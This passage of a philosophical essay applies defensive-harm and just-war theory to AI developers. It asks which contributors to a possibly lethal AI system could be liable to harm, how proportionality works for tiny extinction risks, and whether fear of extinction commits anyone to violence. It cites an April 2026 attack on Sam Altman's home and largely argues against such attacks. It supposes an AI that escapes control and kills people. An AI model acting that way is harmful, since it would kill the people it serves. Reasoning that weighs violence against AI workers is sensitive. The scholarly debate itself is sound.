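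These limits also apply to sabotage by computer. The Stuxnet worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant around 2010. The *Tallinn Manual* (2013), a study of how international law applies to cyber operations, treats this as a use of force but records disagreement about whether it was serious enough to count as an armed attack, which would have entitled Iran to use force in self-defence. A country that disabled a rival's data centre could therefore break the law and give the rival a legal argument for striking back.

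The unilateralist's curse applies to governments too. If six countries can each sabotage AI projects, the one that most overestimates the danger will act first. Requiring the Security Council's approval removes that problem but lets the permanent member that most underestimates the danger block any action. The United States and China, where most of the leading AI companies are based, both have a veto.

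## Which contributors could be liable

Anyone who says that "the developers" are liable to defensive harm has to decide who did what, because thousands of people may contribute to one AI system. Executives order it, researchers train it, and safety staff test it. Investors and customers pay for it, a manufacturer supplies the chips, and officials allow it. A government that bans dangerous AI can stop the whole industry without deciding what each person did.

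The case for liability is strongest if a system will kill everyone unless it is stopped, nothing justifies building it, and the people involved have heard the warnings. Even then, philosophers would disagree about how far liability extends. Most of them developed their views by thinking about war, where the same question arises about soldiers, munitions workers and taxpayers, so their examples involve killing. But for many contributors to an AI system, liability might mean only that they could be made to lose money or a job.

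### Direct and indirect threats

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's Arrows case, Andy is shooting poisoned arrows at Victim. Annabel makes the arrows and Annika dips them in the poison. Victim can defend herself only by killing one of the two women. Some philosophers think that only direct threateners like Andy are liable, or at least liable to be killed. On this view, Victim may not save herself, even though Annabel and Annika seem no better than Andy. Defenders of the view can make an exception for people who work together with the direct threatener.

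Without that exception, the view has a strange result for AI. If a system escapes its makers' control and kills people, every human contributor is an indirect threatener, so no human is liable. If the system is only a weapon, the people who launch it are like Andy. Developers would therefore keep more of their rights by building something more independent, which is probably more dangerous. The exception would make the company's staff liable again, but perhaps not a chip maker that only sells to the company.

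On a more moderate view, indirect threateners can be liable, but their conduct is easier to justify. Suppose Bad Guy will kill you unless you shoot an innocent person. Now suppose instead that he will kill you unless you tell him the code to the safe where he keeps his gun, which he will use to shoot that person himself. Many people think giving him the code is easier to justify than shooting. If a justification prevents liability, a supplier might escape liability in circumstances where the company that trains the system would not, although wanting the profit from a large order would not be a sufficient justification.

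McMahan's account makes people liable if they are morally responsible for an unjust threat, so it can cover more distant contributors. Lazar (2010), in *The Responsibility Dilemma for Killing in War*, tests it with the case of a gunsmith who legally sells a gun to a man without knowing what he intends. The man attacks his former boss. Lazar argues that McMahan must hold the gunsmith minimally responsible, because selling guns is a risky activity, and so must allow the boss to use her as a shield if nothing else would save him. Lazar finds this counterintuitive. A chip maker also sells a product with many harmless uses, but it knows who its biggest customers are and has heard their warnings.

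Distance from the harm is also a poor guide to responsibility. *Causal Contribution in War* (Beebee and Kaiserman 2020) compares two bombers. One lights a slow fuse that sets off the bomb days later. The other's fuse fizzles out, but seconds later lightning strikes the bomb and sets it off. The first bomber contributed more to the resulting death, although his act came much longer before the explosion. Similarly, an investment made five years ago may have contributed more to a dangerous system than an engineer's work last week.

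### Small contributions

Fabre and McMahan both accept that civilians can share responsibility for an unjust war, but deny that most are liable to be killed. Fabre argues that a contribution must be causally significant in its own right. In her examples, which Beebee and Kaiserman quote, tightening screws on tank engines is not significant enough, but taking charge of a factory's sales contracts with the army might be. According to Bazargan's *Noncombatant Immunity and War-Profiteering* (2017), McMahan adds that civilians contribute mainly by paying taxes, which also support many worthy aims.

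On this view, an executive who decides to train the system could be liable to serious harm, as could a researcher who solves a problem that was delaying it. The company's cook and customers could not. Customers' money pays for useful services as well as dangerous research, much as taxes pay for hospitals as well as wars, although subscriptions, unlike taxes, are voluntary.

Bathtub is a case against exempting small contributors. Bad Guy wants to drown Victim and offers $20 to anyone who will help. He holds Victim down while 110 helpers each pour a litre of water into the bath. Since 100 litres are enough to kill Victim, no single helper makes a difference. Yet it seems that Victim may kill at least one helper if that is the only way to escape. The helpers, however, can see that they are taking part in a murder, whereas someone who pays an AI company for help with her tax return is not doing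 anything comparable, even if she has read about the risk. Bathtub shows that a tiny contribution can be enough for liability when the contributor is plainly culpable, a condition most customers don't meet.

Fabre relies on intuition to tell large contributions from small ones, while Beebee and Kaiserman propose a measure. For each event that helped cause an outcome, they take the probability of the outcome given that event and the background circumstances. The event's share is that probability divided by the sum of the probabilities for all the events. Suppose a drunk driver crashes in light rain, and the chance of a crash was 0.9 given the drinking and 0.2 given the rain. The drinking's share is 0.9 ÷ 1.1, or 82%, and the rain's is 18%.

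On this measure, the same job can make a large or a small contribution. Tightening a screw counts for little if anyone could have done it and inspectors would have caught a loose one, but for a lot if only one specialist could have done it and he noticed the problem by chance. Beebee and Kaiserman conclude that the size of people's contributions can't neatly separate soldiers from civilians, or even screw-tighteners from truck drivers. Likewise, a little-known engineer may contribute more to an AI system than a famous researcher.

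Beebee and Kaiserman do not claim that larger contributions make people more liable. Carolina Sartorio goes further in *Causation Doesn't Come in Degrees*, arguing that no causal contribution is larger or smaller than another. If she is right, contributions have no sizes to compare with Fabre's threshold, and anyone who wants to exempt customers would need a different reason, such as what the customers know or what they are paying for.

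### Participants who contribute nothing

Some people try to contribute to a threat and fail. Christie's *Causation and Liability to Defensive Harm* describes a version of the Firing Squad case in which six riflemen are about to wrongfully execute a prisoner of war. Only two of the rifles have real bullets, and none of the riflemen knows which. The prisoner has a hidden gun, and harming any one of the riflemen would scare off the rest. If liability requires a causal contribution, the four without bullets are bystanders, and the prisoner must let himself be shot if he can hit only one of those four.

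Christie finds this hard to accept, because all six men behave the same way. McMahan and Otsuka could reply that all six took a moral gamble and four were lucky. Christie answers that a gamble is fair only if the players know what counts as losing. The riflemen know that they might kill someone, but nobody has told them that they lose their rights only if their rifles are loaded.

Rival AI companies resemble the two women in the philosopher Victor Tadros's case Unread Letter. Veronica and Wilma separately write to a hit man asking him to kill Dan. Veronica's letter arrives, but Wilma's gets lost in the post. Tadros thinks that if Dan can save himself only by using one of them as a shield, he should choose Veronica, because she will have killed him if he dies. Christie replies that Wilma has done more than let Dan die, since she tried to kill him. A company that loses the race to build a lethal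 system has been as reckless as the winner, but it has not tried to kill anyone, so even Christie's reply doesn't show that it is liable.

McMahan could find no principled limit to liability for failed attempts. In *Complicitous Liability in War*, Bazargan (2013) gives the extreme example of a failed murderer who could be liable to be killed to prevent an unrelated murder on the other side of the world. Bazargan (now Bazargan-Forward) thinks that taking part in a shared project is what connects someone whose actions are ineffective to a threat.

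His main example is a bank robbery, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells as Redundant Lookout. Bob is a gang's lookout, but he falls asleep at once, and the gang would have robbed the bank without a lookout. The robbers threaten to kill a witness. A passer-by can save her only by shooting Bob, which will make the others flee. Bob has contributed nothing to the threat, but he still seems liable.

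Bazargan's explanation starts from participatory intentions, his term for intentions to act in a role whose function is to contribute to a joint act. People who have such intentions towards the same act share a project. By taking on a role, each of them makes it his function to help bring the act about, and so becomes partly its author even if he achieves nothing. He is then partly liable for what the others foreseeably do to further the project's aims. How liable he is depends partly on how much his role is *supposed* to contribute.

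A participant can be complicit without caring about the aim. A soldier who fights only for the pay is complicit, but one who serves under threat of a long prison sentence is not. Military scientists and senior officials can be more complicit than ordinary soldiers, while taxpayers are barely complicit because their role is supposed to contribute so little.

On this account, an AI company's executives and leading researchers would be the most complicit contributors, and a research team whose experiments all failed would be as complicit as one whose experiments worked. Customers have no role in building the system. Unlike the robbery gang, which planned to kill witnesses, the company doesn't plan to kill anyone. But its staff deliberately build a system that they have heard might kill people, so Bazargan could say they are complicit in imposing the risk.

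### People who profit and people who permit

An investor who gives a company money to train its next system contributes to that system, but one who buys shares from another investor may contribute almost nothing and still profit. Bazargan argues that some war profiteers are liable even if they contributed nothing to the war. These profiteers trade in large quantities of goods that armed forces have stolen from civilians, and culpably refuse to return the goods or their value. This argument doesn't easily extend to AI investors, because it depends on a duty to return what was taken. Bazargan also thinks that failing in that duty doesn't usually make anyone liable to lethal force, partly because there are usually other ways to recover the money.

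Officials who permit dangerous AI mostly fail to prevent harm, and philosophers disagree about how much defensive harm such a failure can make someone liable to. In the case River, Jimmy is drowning, and Sally could easily pull him out but doesn't want to get her shoes wet. He can save himself by knocking her into the water and using her body to climb out, but piranhas will eat one of her fingers. Sally had no duty to give up a finger to rescue him. Fabre and others think she became liable to lose it when she refused the easy rescue. The legal philosopher Adil Haque thinks she is liable only to as much harm as she originally had a duty to bear.

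An official's neglect may be worse than Sally's, because protecting the public is part of the job. But Sally can see that Jimmy is drowning, whereas a legislator who votes against a ban may sincerely believe that the danger is small or that the ban would cause deaths by delaying new medicines. If he has been negligent, voters can remove him from office whether or not he is liable to defensive harm.

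### Too many people or almost nobody

The table applies four views to these roles, still assuming that the system is lethal and unjustified. "Yes" means the contributor is liable to some harm, not necessarily serious harm.

| Role | Only direct threateners are liable | Only substantial contributors are liable (Fabre, McMahan on civilians) | Any responsible contributor is liable | Participants in a shared project are liable (Bazargan) |
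|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executives | Only if the system counts as their weapon | Yes | Yes | Yes, to a high degree |
| Researchers who make the system more powerful | Only if the system counts as their weapon | Some of them | Yes | Yes |
| Safety staff | No | Only if they mainly speed the work up | Yes, unless their work is justified | Depends on what the job is for |
| Investors | No | Perhaps the largest | Yes | Perhaps, if they help to run the company |
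| Chip makers | No | Perhaps the firm, but few of its workers | Yes | Doubtful |
| Paying customers | No | No | Yes, if they know of the risk | Barely, if at all |
| Permissive officials | No | Rarely | Yes, if failing to act counts | No, unless they join the project |

Lazar calls the equivalent problem in war the responsibility dilemma. A large American aircraft carrier has a crew of more than 5,500 but carries only 60 to 80 aircraft, so most of the crew contribute to attacks only indirectly. If such contributions make a sailor liable to be killed, similar contributions seem to make many civilians liable too, including a maths teacher whose former pupil becomes a gunner. If they don't, many enemy soldiers are not liable, and even a country with a just cause can hardly fight without wrongly killing people.

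For AI, a low threshold of contribution would make paying users and the electricians who wired the data centre liable. It is hard to believe that all these people have lost their right not to be seriously harmed. A high threshold might exempt nearly everyone in the company, since each engineer did only a small part of the work. An executive could also argue that he wrote none of the code and that the board would have replaced him if he had refused.

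The high threshold is a serious problem in war because it seems to stop countries from defending themselves. It is less of a problem for people who want to stop dangerous AI, because courts and legislatures can protect the public by acting against a company even if no individual in it is liable to serious harm.

Liability could also come in degrees. The philosopher Bradley Strawser proposes new categories of enemy based on how responsible people are, such as first-, second- and third-degree combatants. In *Killing Minimally Responsible Threats* (2014), Bazargan multiplies the harm that a person threatens by her percentage of moral responsibility for it. Someone who is 5% responsible for threatening a death would be liable to a harm one-twentieth as bad as death, and anything worse would need a lesser-evil justification. This could make a customer liable only to pay a higher price. But nobody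 knows how to assign such percentages, and Bazargan's formula covers a threat to one victim. If it applied to eight billion deaths added together, even a tiny percentage of responsibility would make someone liable to enormous harm.

### The safety researcher

A safety researcher may make a system less dangerous and still help the company advance. For example, training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers grew partly out of safety research, and it helped turn language models into products people would pay for.

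If a researcher's safety tests make a catastrophe less likely overall, she is helping to avert the threat, and harming her would make everyone less safe. It is often hard to tell whether they do, because the tests might reveal a dangerous flaw or might reassure regulators who would otherwise have intervened.

On Bazargan's account, a safety researcher's liability depends less on the effects of her work than on the function of her job. Lazar mentions military lawyers, who are supposed to restrain the army that employs them. A researcher with the power to stop a launch has a similar role. A researcher whose job is to make the product more reliable for customers has a role in selling it, even if she took the job because she fears extinction. Treating her as complicit seems unfair if her work reduces the danger. Bazargan leaves open whether a soldier who joins an unjust army to sabotage it is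 complicit. The soldier could say that he never intended to do his part, but most safety researchers couldn't say the same because they intend to do their jobs.

Her best defence is therefore that her work is justified. If it really reduces the risk and she has no better way to reduce it, McMahan, Quong and Frowe could all agree that she is not liable.

### The replaceable employee

An engineer might say that if he left, the company would hire someone equally good the next day. Beebee and Kaiserman's measure gives him some support. Suppose everyone else's work counts as a single cause, and the system has a 50% chance of being finished given his work. If he is hard to replace, the chance given everyone else's work might be only 25%, which makes his share 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.25), or 67%. If he is easy to replace, that chance might be 95%, and his share falls to 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.95), or 34%. Counting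 each colleague's work as a separate cause could make his share far smaller.

A smaller share makes a contributor less liable only if the size of a contribution matters, which Tadros denies. The cases suggest that being dispensable is not much of a defence. The gang didn't need Bob, and Bad Guy could have managed without any one of his helpers, yet they still seem liable. Similarly, a hired killer loses his right not to be stopped even if his employer has another killer ready.

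Because of the second killer, stopping the first may not save anyone. If it wouldn't, harming the first killer is as pointless as harming Adversary after Victim has swallowed the poison. He is then not liable to be harmed, according to accounts that limit liability to harm that would avert a threat. Being replaceable can therefore protect a person from liability, but only because defence against him would be useless, and his act is no less wrong.

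Contributors who are each replaceable may not be replaceable as a group. In Bathtub, Victim still drowns if one of the 110 helpers walks away, but survives if 11 do, because only 99 litres then go into the bath. Similarly, an engineer may be right that his own resignation would change nothing, even if the resignation of his whole team would.

### What an attacker would not know

Lazar says that judging how responsible an enemy soldier is requires knowing his personal history, why he chose to fight, how he is connected to a particular threat, and what he believes and intends. He thinks this is impossible in battle. Someone outside an AI company faces much the same difficulty in judging its employees. A job title doesn't show whether an employee takes the risk seriously, spends her days arguing for delay, or is about to report the company to a regulator. Beebee and Kaiserman note that even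 a worker at a bomb factory may have been off work on the day her colleagues made a particular bomb. The verdicts in the table are about roles, so they can't establish that any particular person is liable.

McMahan holds that soldiers on the just side may presume that enemy soldiers are liable, because he thinks the overwhelming majority are at least somewhat culpable. Nobody has good grounds to presume the same about AI workers, because many of them doubt that the risk is serious, work to reduce it, or have nothing to do with the most dangerous systems.

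According to Lazar, anyone who kills while knowing that he can't tell who is liable chooses to kill indiscriminately. That makes him fully responsible for the threat he poses, and so liable to be killed himself. In war this leads to a paradox, because soldiers fighting for a just cause would also be liable to be killed. There is no paradox in applying it to someone who attacks AI workers based on a guess about their roles and beliefs. He would be a culpable threatener, and his victims or the police could use necessary and proportionate force to stop him.

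## Proportionality when the probability is small and the loss is total

Someone who knew which contributors were liable would still have to decide how much harm to them was proportionate. When a threatened harm is uncertain, the obvious method is to multiply its size by its probability. A 10% chance that ten people will die amounts to one expected death, so one might treat removing that risk as about as important as saving one person for certain.

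This method gives strange answers when applied to extinction. Suppose a graduate student's research raises the chance that AI will kill everyone by one in a billion. The world has about 8.2 billion people, so her work causes about eight expected deaths. If expected deaths count the same as actual ones, killing her would count as taking one life to save eight. Hardly anyone would accept that. The same reasoning would also justify killing the teacher who first interested her in computers and the official who approved her visa. Either the multiplication or the numbers that go into it must be wrong.

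### Acting early against an unlikely attack

Peter Vallentyne comes closest to accepting that the size of a harm should be multiplied by its probability. In *Foreword for the Participants in the Penn Workshop on Targeted Killing*, he says that people can have a right to kill in self-defence even if the attack is far off and unlikely, provided that the probability-weighted harm is great enough.

The principle behind this comes from Vallentyne's *Enforcement Rights against Non-Culpable Non-Just Intrusion* (2011), which says that a defender has a right to harm someone if doing so reduces the expected harm that she would wrongly suffer, no equally good option is better for the target, and the harm is proportionate. Suppose a man is about to flip a light switch that, unknown to him, will do ten units of harm to the defender. She can do nothing, avoid all harm by doing ten units to him, or reduce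 her own harm to one unit by doing two units to him. The man isn't responsible for the threat, so his harm matters as much as hers. The third option has the smallest total harm, three units, so doing two units to him is proportionate but doing ten is not. If he were fully responsible for the threat, Vallentyne would add the ten units that the man threatens to this minimum, making any option with a total of up to thirteen acceptable, including doing ten units to him. Vallentyne admits that he has no compelling argument for adding exactly this amount.

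One objection is that the principle allows force against people who will probably never hurt anyone, such as someone with a 1% chance of attacking in ten years. Vallentyne replies that such a person is responsible for little or none of the expected harm, so the limits on harming them are strict. But Vallentyne accepts that some force could be permissible, and thinks common sense is wrong to rule it out. He sees no difference in principle between a person who is 90% likely to attack in two minutes and one who is 90% likely to attack in two years. The longer delay usually gives the defender more options, so force is less likely to be necessary. He adds that in practice people know so little that it may be wise to use force only against attacks that are under way, imminent or very likely.

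Another objection is that a defence might enrage the target into attacking many other people. Vallentyne answers that his principle implies only that the defender doesn't wrong the target, and that she may still wrong the others. So even if a defensive act didn't wrong an AI developer, it could still be wrong because of its effects on everyone else.

### Imminence and thresholds

Criminal law has traditionally allowed defensive force only against an imminent attack. The legal scholar Paul Robinson describes a case in which this rule seems too strict. A kidnapper tells his captive that he will kill him in a week. Each morning the kidnapper brings food, which gives the captive a chance to kill him and escape. It would be absurd to make the captive wait until the last day. This supports Vallentyne's view that timing matters mainly as evidence of whether force is necessary.

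In a 2004 article, Ferzan defended imminence on a different ground, arguing that it shows someone has actually become an aggressor. Without it, a defender may be using force against a person who has only thought about attacking and could still change his mind. Robinson's kidnapper is already an aggressor, so that case doesn't refute her argument. AI developers are harder to classify. They have already acted, but what they have done isn't an attack, and what happens next may depend more on the system than on any further choice they make.

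One could require a high probability of harm instead of imminence. In *In dubious battle*, Lazar rejects requiring anyone who kills to have proof beyond reasonable doubt, the standard of criminal trials. Hardly any AI worker could be a legitimate target on that standard, since nobody can show that a particular worker will cause a death. But any fixed threshold ignores the stakes. It would be odd if 95% certainty justified killing to defend one person but 94% did not justify killing to defend a million. Lazar instead proposes building people's rights into decision theory, the formal study of choice under uncertainty, which makes probabilities matter again.

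Tomlin's *Violence in Proportion* (2025) includes a chapter on proportionality under uncertainty, and he has argued that simply comparing expected harm with expected good is a mistake. An invented example shows how that comparison can mislead. One man will certainly kill one person, and another has a one in a thousand chance of killing a thousand people. The expected number of deaths is one in both cases, but anyone who kills the second man will almost certainly have killed someone who was never going to hurt anybody.

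### An example with invented numbers

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10,000 people contribute equally to an AI system that has a 10% chance of killing everyone. Each contributor raises everyone's risk of death by 1 in 100,000. Frowe gives a careful driver on his way to the cinema the same chance of endangering a pedestrian. Across the world's 8.2 billion people, the risk added by each contributor comes to 82,000 expected deaths.

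If 8.2 billion careful drivers each imposed that risk on a different pedestrian, about 82,000 pedestrians would actually be in danger. The AI contributor's 82,000 is instead an average of two outcomes, weighted by their probability. There is a 99,999 in 100,000 chance that his work makes no difference to whether anyone lives, and a 1 in 100,000 chance that it kills everyone.

An attacker also can't count all those deaths as prevented. In *Necessity and Proportionality in Morality and Law*, McMahan holds that the relevant benefit is mainly the harm that the act itself would prevent. Thomas Hurka similarly argues in *Proportionality and Necessity* that if a war has little chance of achieving its aims, its destructiveness is out of proportion to its expected benefits. If the company would replace our contributor with someone nearly as good, for example, stopping him might remove only 1% of the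 risk he adds.

| Quantity | Chance that everyone dies | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| The whole project's risk | 1 in 10 | 820 million |
| One contributor's share | 1 in 100,000 | 82,000 |
| The part that stopping him would remove | 1 in 10 million | 820 |

Only the last row counts as a benefit of stopping him. An attacker who claims to be preventing 820 million deaths exaggerates that benefit by a factor of a million.

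Correcting the exaggeration doesn't solve the puzzle, because 820 is still much more than one. With 8.2 billion lives at stake, any act that lowers the risk by more than one in 8.2 billion prevents more than one expected death. But nobody can measure effects that small, or even tell whether they are good or bad. If stopping the contributor also made the company more secretive and that raised the risk by one in a million, the act would cause 7,380 more expected deaths than it prevented. Anyone who relies on the multiplication has to include such possible harms, which can easily outweigh the benefit.

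It is also hard to say what would have happened otherwise. If a treaty was going to end the project next year, stopping the contributor prevents at most a year of his work. McMahan used to think that one should compare a defensive act with doing nothing to prevent the harm, but unpublished work by the philosopher Ben Bronner has convinced him that no single formula gives the right comparison in every case. Tomlin spends three chapters on the problem.

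Vallentyne's published principle gives a surprisingly mild result because it counts only harm to the defender herself. If a death is 100,000 units of harm, the contributor imposes one expected unit on her. If he is fully responsible for that unit and she could remove all of it, the formula permits her to do him up to two units of harm, which is about as bad as losing seven hours of life for someone with forty years left. The principle gives only a sufficient condition for permissible force, so it doesn't rule out doing more, and Vallentyne thinks the limits are far weaker against culpable people. He also hopes to extend the principle to the defence of others. If the extended version let a defender add up everyone's one unit, she would have 8.2 billion units to weigh against the 100,000 units of the contributor's death.

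### Adding up other people's risks

Philosophers disagree about whether one may add up claims in this way. Most people think that saving one life matters more than curing any number of headaches, yet many would let one person die to save thousands of others from losing their legs. Limited aggregation, also called partial aggregation, fits both judgements. On this view, many smaller harms can together outweigh a larger one if they are serious enough by comparison, but trivial harms never can.

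It is unclear how to apply this to risks. One approach, called *ex ante*, is to consider each person's prospects before anyone knows what will happen. A 1 in 100,000 risk of death is trivial beside certain death, so no number of people facing that risk could together justify killing the contributor. Their combined claims might still justify imposing a much smaller burden on him, such as an afternoon of safety paperwork. This fits ordinary judgements about small risks quite well.

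The other approach, called *ex post*, looks at the possible outcomes. If the catastrophe happens, 8.2 billion people lose their lives, and none of those losses is trivial. If we discount each person's loss for its improbability before adding the losses together, we again have billions of trivial claims, but if we add first and then discount, we again get 82,000 expected deaths.

Suppose you must choose between saving 100 Texans who will otherwise certainly die and removing a 1 in 10,000 chance that eight million New Yorkers will all be killed. That risk amounts to 800 expected deaths. In *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, Francis (2024) argues against the most popular versions of both approaches and concludes that we should sometimes protect the large group from a small risk instead of saving the few from certain death. If that is right, limited aggregation doesn't automatically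 rule out acting on a large expected number of deaths. But the Texans in this case die because nobody rescues them, and killing 100 Texans to protect New York would be much harder to justify.

The *ex ante* approach also has trouble with risks that accumulate. The claim against each of the 10,000 contributors is trivial, but together the contributors give everyone a 10% chance of dying. Lazar discusses a related problem in *Limited Aggregation and Risk*. It seems right to prevent a huge number of headaches instead of a tiny risk of one death, but if we make that choice often enough, somebody will die for the sake of headaches. Norcross (1998) concludes in *Great harms from small benefits grow* that most people are already committed to letting headaches outweigh a death. One of his premises is that one person dying is better than five million people each running a one in a million risk of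 dying. This is most convincing when the risks are independent, because about five people will then probably die, but the risks of extinction are not independent.

The dispute is still open. The philosopher Tom Dougherty argues that people can't consistently expose one another to negligible risks of death for small benefits while refusing to let small benefits to many people outweigh a life. *Permissibility and the aggregation of risks* replies that his argument rests on an ambiguity about what is supposed to be permissible.

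For AI, it matters a great deal whether one assesses a single contributor or the whole project. Someone facing a 10% chance of death from the project has a serious claim against it, even before anyone else's claim is counted. That claim is a good reason for a court or legislature to stop the project, since either can stop all 10,000 contributors at once. It gives much less support to harming one contributor, because that would leave nearly all of the risk in place.

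### Limits on harming a liable person

If a contributor is liable to some harm, Quong thinks the limit on that harm depends on the importance of the right he threatens, not on how culpable he is. In a pair of cases from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dave decides to mug someone and has no excuse, while Eric is about to commit an identical mugging under mild pressure from others. Quong finds it hard to believe that some amount of force would be proportionate against Dave but excessive against Eric. McMahan, by contrast, lets the limit vary with culpability, so the indifferent developer would be liable to more harm than the accepting one even if both added the same risk.

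On Quong's view, if both developers were liable, the same limit would apply to both and would depend on which right they threatened. If it is the right not to be killed, even a tiny contribution might seem to make a person liable to severe harm. If it is a right not to face an extra 1 in 100,000 risk of death, the right is minor, and most people don't think careful drivers violate it. The second description fits our contributor better, since he will almost certainly kill nobody, and threatening that minor right would justify only slight harm to him.

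McMahan's idea of a combined justification could remove much of this protection. If a defence requires more harm than the threatener is liable to, the excess may still be permissible as the lesser evil, just as the same harm to a bystander might be. Steinhoff is sceptical of such justifications. If McMahan is right, a strict limit on liability gives the contributor little protection from someone who thinks 82,000 lives depend on stopping him.

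When many people are liable, Frances Kamm argues that one should compare the harm to each wrongdoer with the wrong he would do, one at a time. If the harm is not excessive in any single comparison, the defence as a whole is not excessive. That would put no limit on how many attackers a defender could kill to save one victim, which seems especially harsh if the attackers are only slightly to blame. Tomlin is among those who think that the badness of killing so many people can outweigh the fact that each of them is liable. If he is right, showing that each member of a large AI team was liable to some harm would not show that harming them all was proportionate.

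### Bystanders

Harm to bystanders has to meet the stricter standard of wide proportionality. In *The Limits of Self-Defense*, McMahan finds it reasonable to think that killing two bystanders as a side effect of saving 100 people from being murdered would be proportionate. Philosophers worked out this standard for actual deaths, so we can't simply substitute expected ones. If we did, preventing 82,000 expected deaths would justify killing 1,640 bystanders, even though there would be a 99,999 in 100,000 chance that killing them saved no one.

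McMahan argues that how much harm to bystanders is proportionate also depends on whether the harm is a means or a side effect, whether the act prevents a harm or provides a benefit, and whether one person suffers all the harm or many people share it. A law that delays a new drug harms patients as a side effect and spreads the harm among many of them, whereas an attack that kills a cleaner concentrates it on one person. Even Vallentyne, who allows so much harm to future attackers, thinks that harming innocent bystanders is almost absolutely prohibited. He therefore doubts that targeted killing by governments is permissible in practice, and the prohibition would apply at least as strongly to a private attacker.

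### Whether future generations count

Extinction would also prevent everyone who might have lived later from existing. If we count ten trillion future people (another invented number), raising the risk by 1 in 100,000 means an expected loss of 100 million lives, which makes the puzzle much worse. Even raising it by 1 in ten trillion would mean an expected loss of one life.

It isn't clear who could claim this loss, since people who never exist have no rights to violate. Bowen and Goodrich would still count it toward liability, but they don't claim that the amount of harm to which someone is liable grows in proportion to the number of possible people.

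Longtermists hold that improving the far future is among the most important things people can do, because so many people may live in it. Emma Curran (2022) argues in *Longtermism, aggregation, and catastrophic risk* that this view conflicts with plausible doubts about adding up different people's claims. Any particular future person gains very little, in expectation, from an effort to reduce the risk of catastrophe, so each has only a weak complaint if nobody makes the effort. Even if future lives are worth as much as present ones, an enormous number of weak complaints may not outweigh one very strong complaint, such as that of a person whom someone proposes to kill.

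There may also be far fewer future people than longtermists suppose. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, criticises calculations that leave out the other dangers humanity will face. If every later century carried a 20% chance of extinction, humanity would last only about four more full centuries on average after surviving this one. That is still a great deal to lose, but far less than the millions of years used in some calculations.

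Living people can at least claim part of the loss as their own. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues that much of what people do, from cancer research to raising children, would seem pointless to them if humanity were about to end. This adds to the claims of the 8.2 billion people alive now, but it doesn't add the claims of trillions of future people.

### Whose estimate should count

Everything so far has assumed that we know the probability. Published estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction, or something comparable, differ enormously:

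- Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for work on neural networks, has put it below 0.01%.
- In a 2022 forecasting tournament, people with excellent records as forecasters gave a median of 0.38% for extinction by 2100. The AI specialists taking part gave 3%.
- In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts, the median was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. The question also covered permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity.
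- Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the same Turing Award, said in December 2024 that the chance of extinction within thirty years was 10% to 20%.
- The Anthropic researcher who spoke out in September 2026 put it above 10%.
- Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, has put it above 99%.

The highest figure is about 10,000 times the lowest. The tournament and the survey are also old for this field, because both predate the present systems.

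Averaging people's estimates doesn't settle the probability. Five people's estimates of 0.01%, 0.38%, 5%, 10% and 99% have an ordinary average of about 23%, a median of 5% and a geometric mean of about 1.8%. Some forecasters prefer the geometric mean because one extreme estimate affects it less. The highest of these results is more than twelve times the lowest, and the five people weren't all answering the same question.

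Vallentyne avoids the question of whose estimate counts by using objective probabilities, which are the real tendencies of events to happen, regardless of what anyone believes. But he notes that if the world is deterministic, all such probabilities are zero or one. In any case, a defender can't know these probabilities directly, so she has to rely on somebody's estimate.

A defender's own estimate of the probability of extinction shouldn't determine whether her use of force is proportionate. If each defender acted on her own estimate, the decision would fall to whoever is most frightened, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. The developer's estimate is a fair basis for judging how much he is to blame, since he can hardly complain if others take him at his word. But it shouldn't determine proportionality either, because it may be mistaken, and bystanders who would suffer from an attack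 on him never agreed to be bound by it.

A defender owes a justification to the people she harms, so they can reasonably expect her to rely on evidence they could examine and challenge, rather than a number she finds convincing. For a disputed technical risk, this suggests using an estimate from a public body that has heard the disagreement, such as a regulator, a court or an international panel. Such bodies can be wrong or influenced by the industry they oversee, but people can at least see how they reached their conclusion.

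The need for an agreed estimate also depends on the size of the burden. Even a 0.38% chance of extinction from AI amounts to about 31 million expected deaths, which is easily enough to justify compulsory safety tests that reduce the risk. People who accept the forecasters' estimate and people who accept Hinton's can therefore support the same tests. Killing or seriously injuring someone requires much stronger evidence, and of a different kind, because the benefit of an attack depends on how much it would change the risk. All the published estimates concern the total risk, and nobody has a credible estimate of that change.

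## Necessity and the chance of success

Some critics think that people who fear extinction from AI are already committed to violence, whether or not they admit it. After the April 2026 attack on Sam Altman's home, Mowshowitz collected social media posts making this charge. Several said that anyone who condemned the attack could not believe that AI might kill everyone. dossier.today's *AI Doomers Built a Radical Ideology* makes the charge at greater length. It accepts that the condemnations seem sincere, but claims that people who warn of extinction have built an ideology with "no logical ceiling on justified action". It asks what they will do if campaigning fails and the AI companies carry on.

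### What the charge leaves out

The critics' inference is short:

1. AI may kill everyone.
2. The greater a threatened harm, the more extreme the response it justifies.
3. So violence against the people who build AI is justified.

The article attributes the second step to utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences. But even a utilitarian needs the further premise that violence would make extinction less likely. Yudkowsky compares the inference to asking how sure a parent must be that a child has terminal cancer before starting to kill puppies. The parent's certainty is irrelevant because killing puppies doesn't cure cancer.

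Anyone who defends the violence and isn't a utilitarian must also show that it would meet the other conditions on defensive harm, including liability, proportionality, necessity and perhaps authority. Someone can believe that AI will probably kill everyone and still deny that an attack would meet any of these conditions.

A variant of the charge is that people who warn of extinction but don't turn to violence must not believe their own warnings. Yudkowsky replies that in 1945 many people expected nuclear weapons to spread and eventually be used, and they worked for international controls. They didn't attack the owners of uranium mines to prove their sincerity, because that would not have stopped the spread.

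The critics are right that saying violence "wouldn't work" can sound like saying "we would do it if it worked". Mowshowitz answers that writers dwell on effectiveness because nearly everyone already agrees that such violence is immoral. A similar worry arises about war. Lazar describes an argument that civilians are protected only because attacking them is never necessary, which makes their protection depend on evidence about what wins wars.

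People who fear extinction may have to accept that force would be permissible if it were proportionate, aimed only at liable people, sure to work and the only way to save everyone. But almost everyone except pacifists accepts something similar about any deadly threat, and people can accept it without believing that an attack on an AI company meets those conditions.

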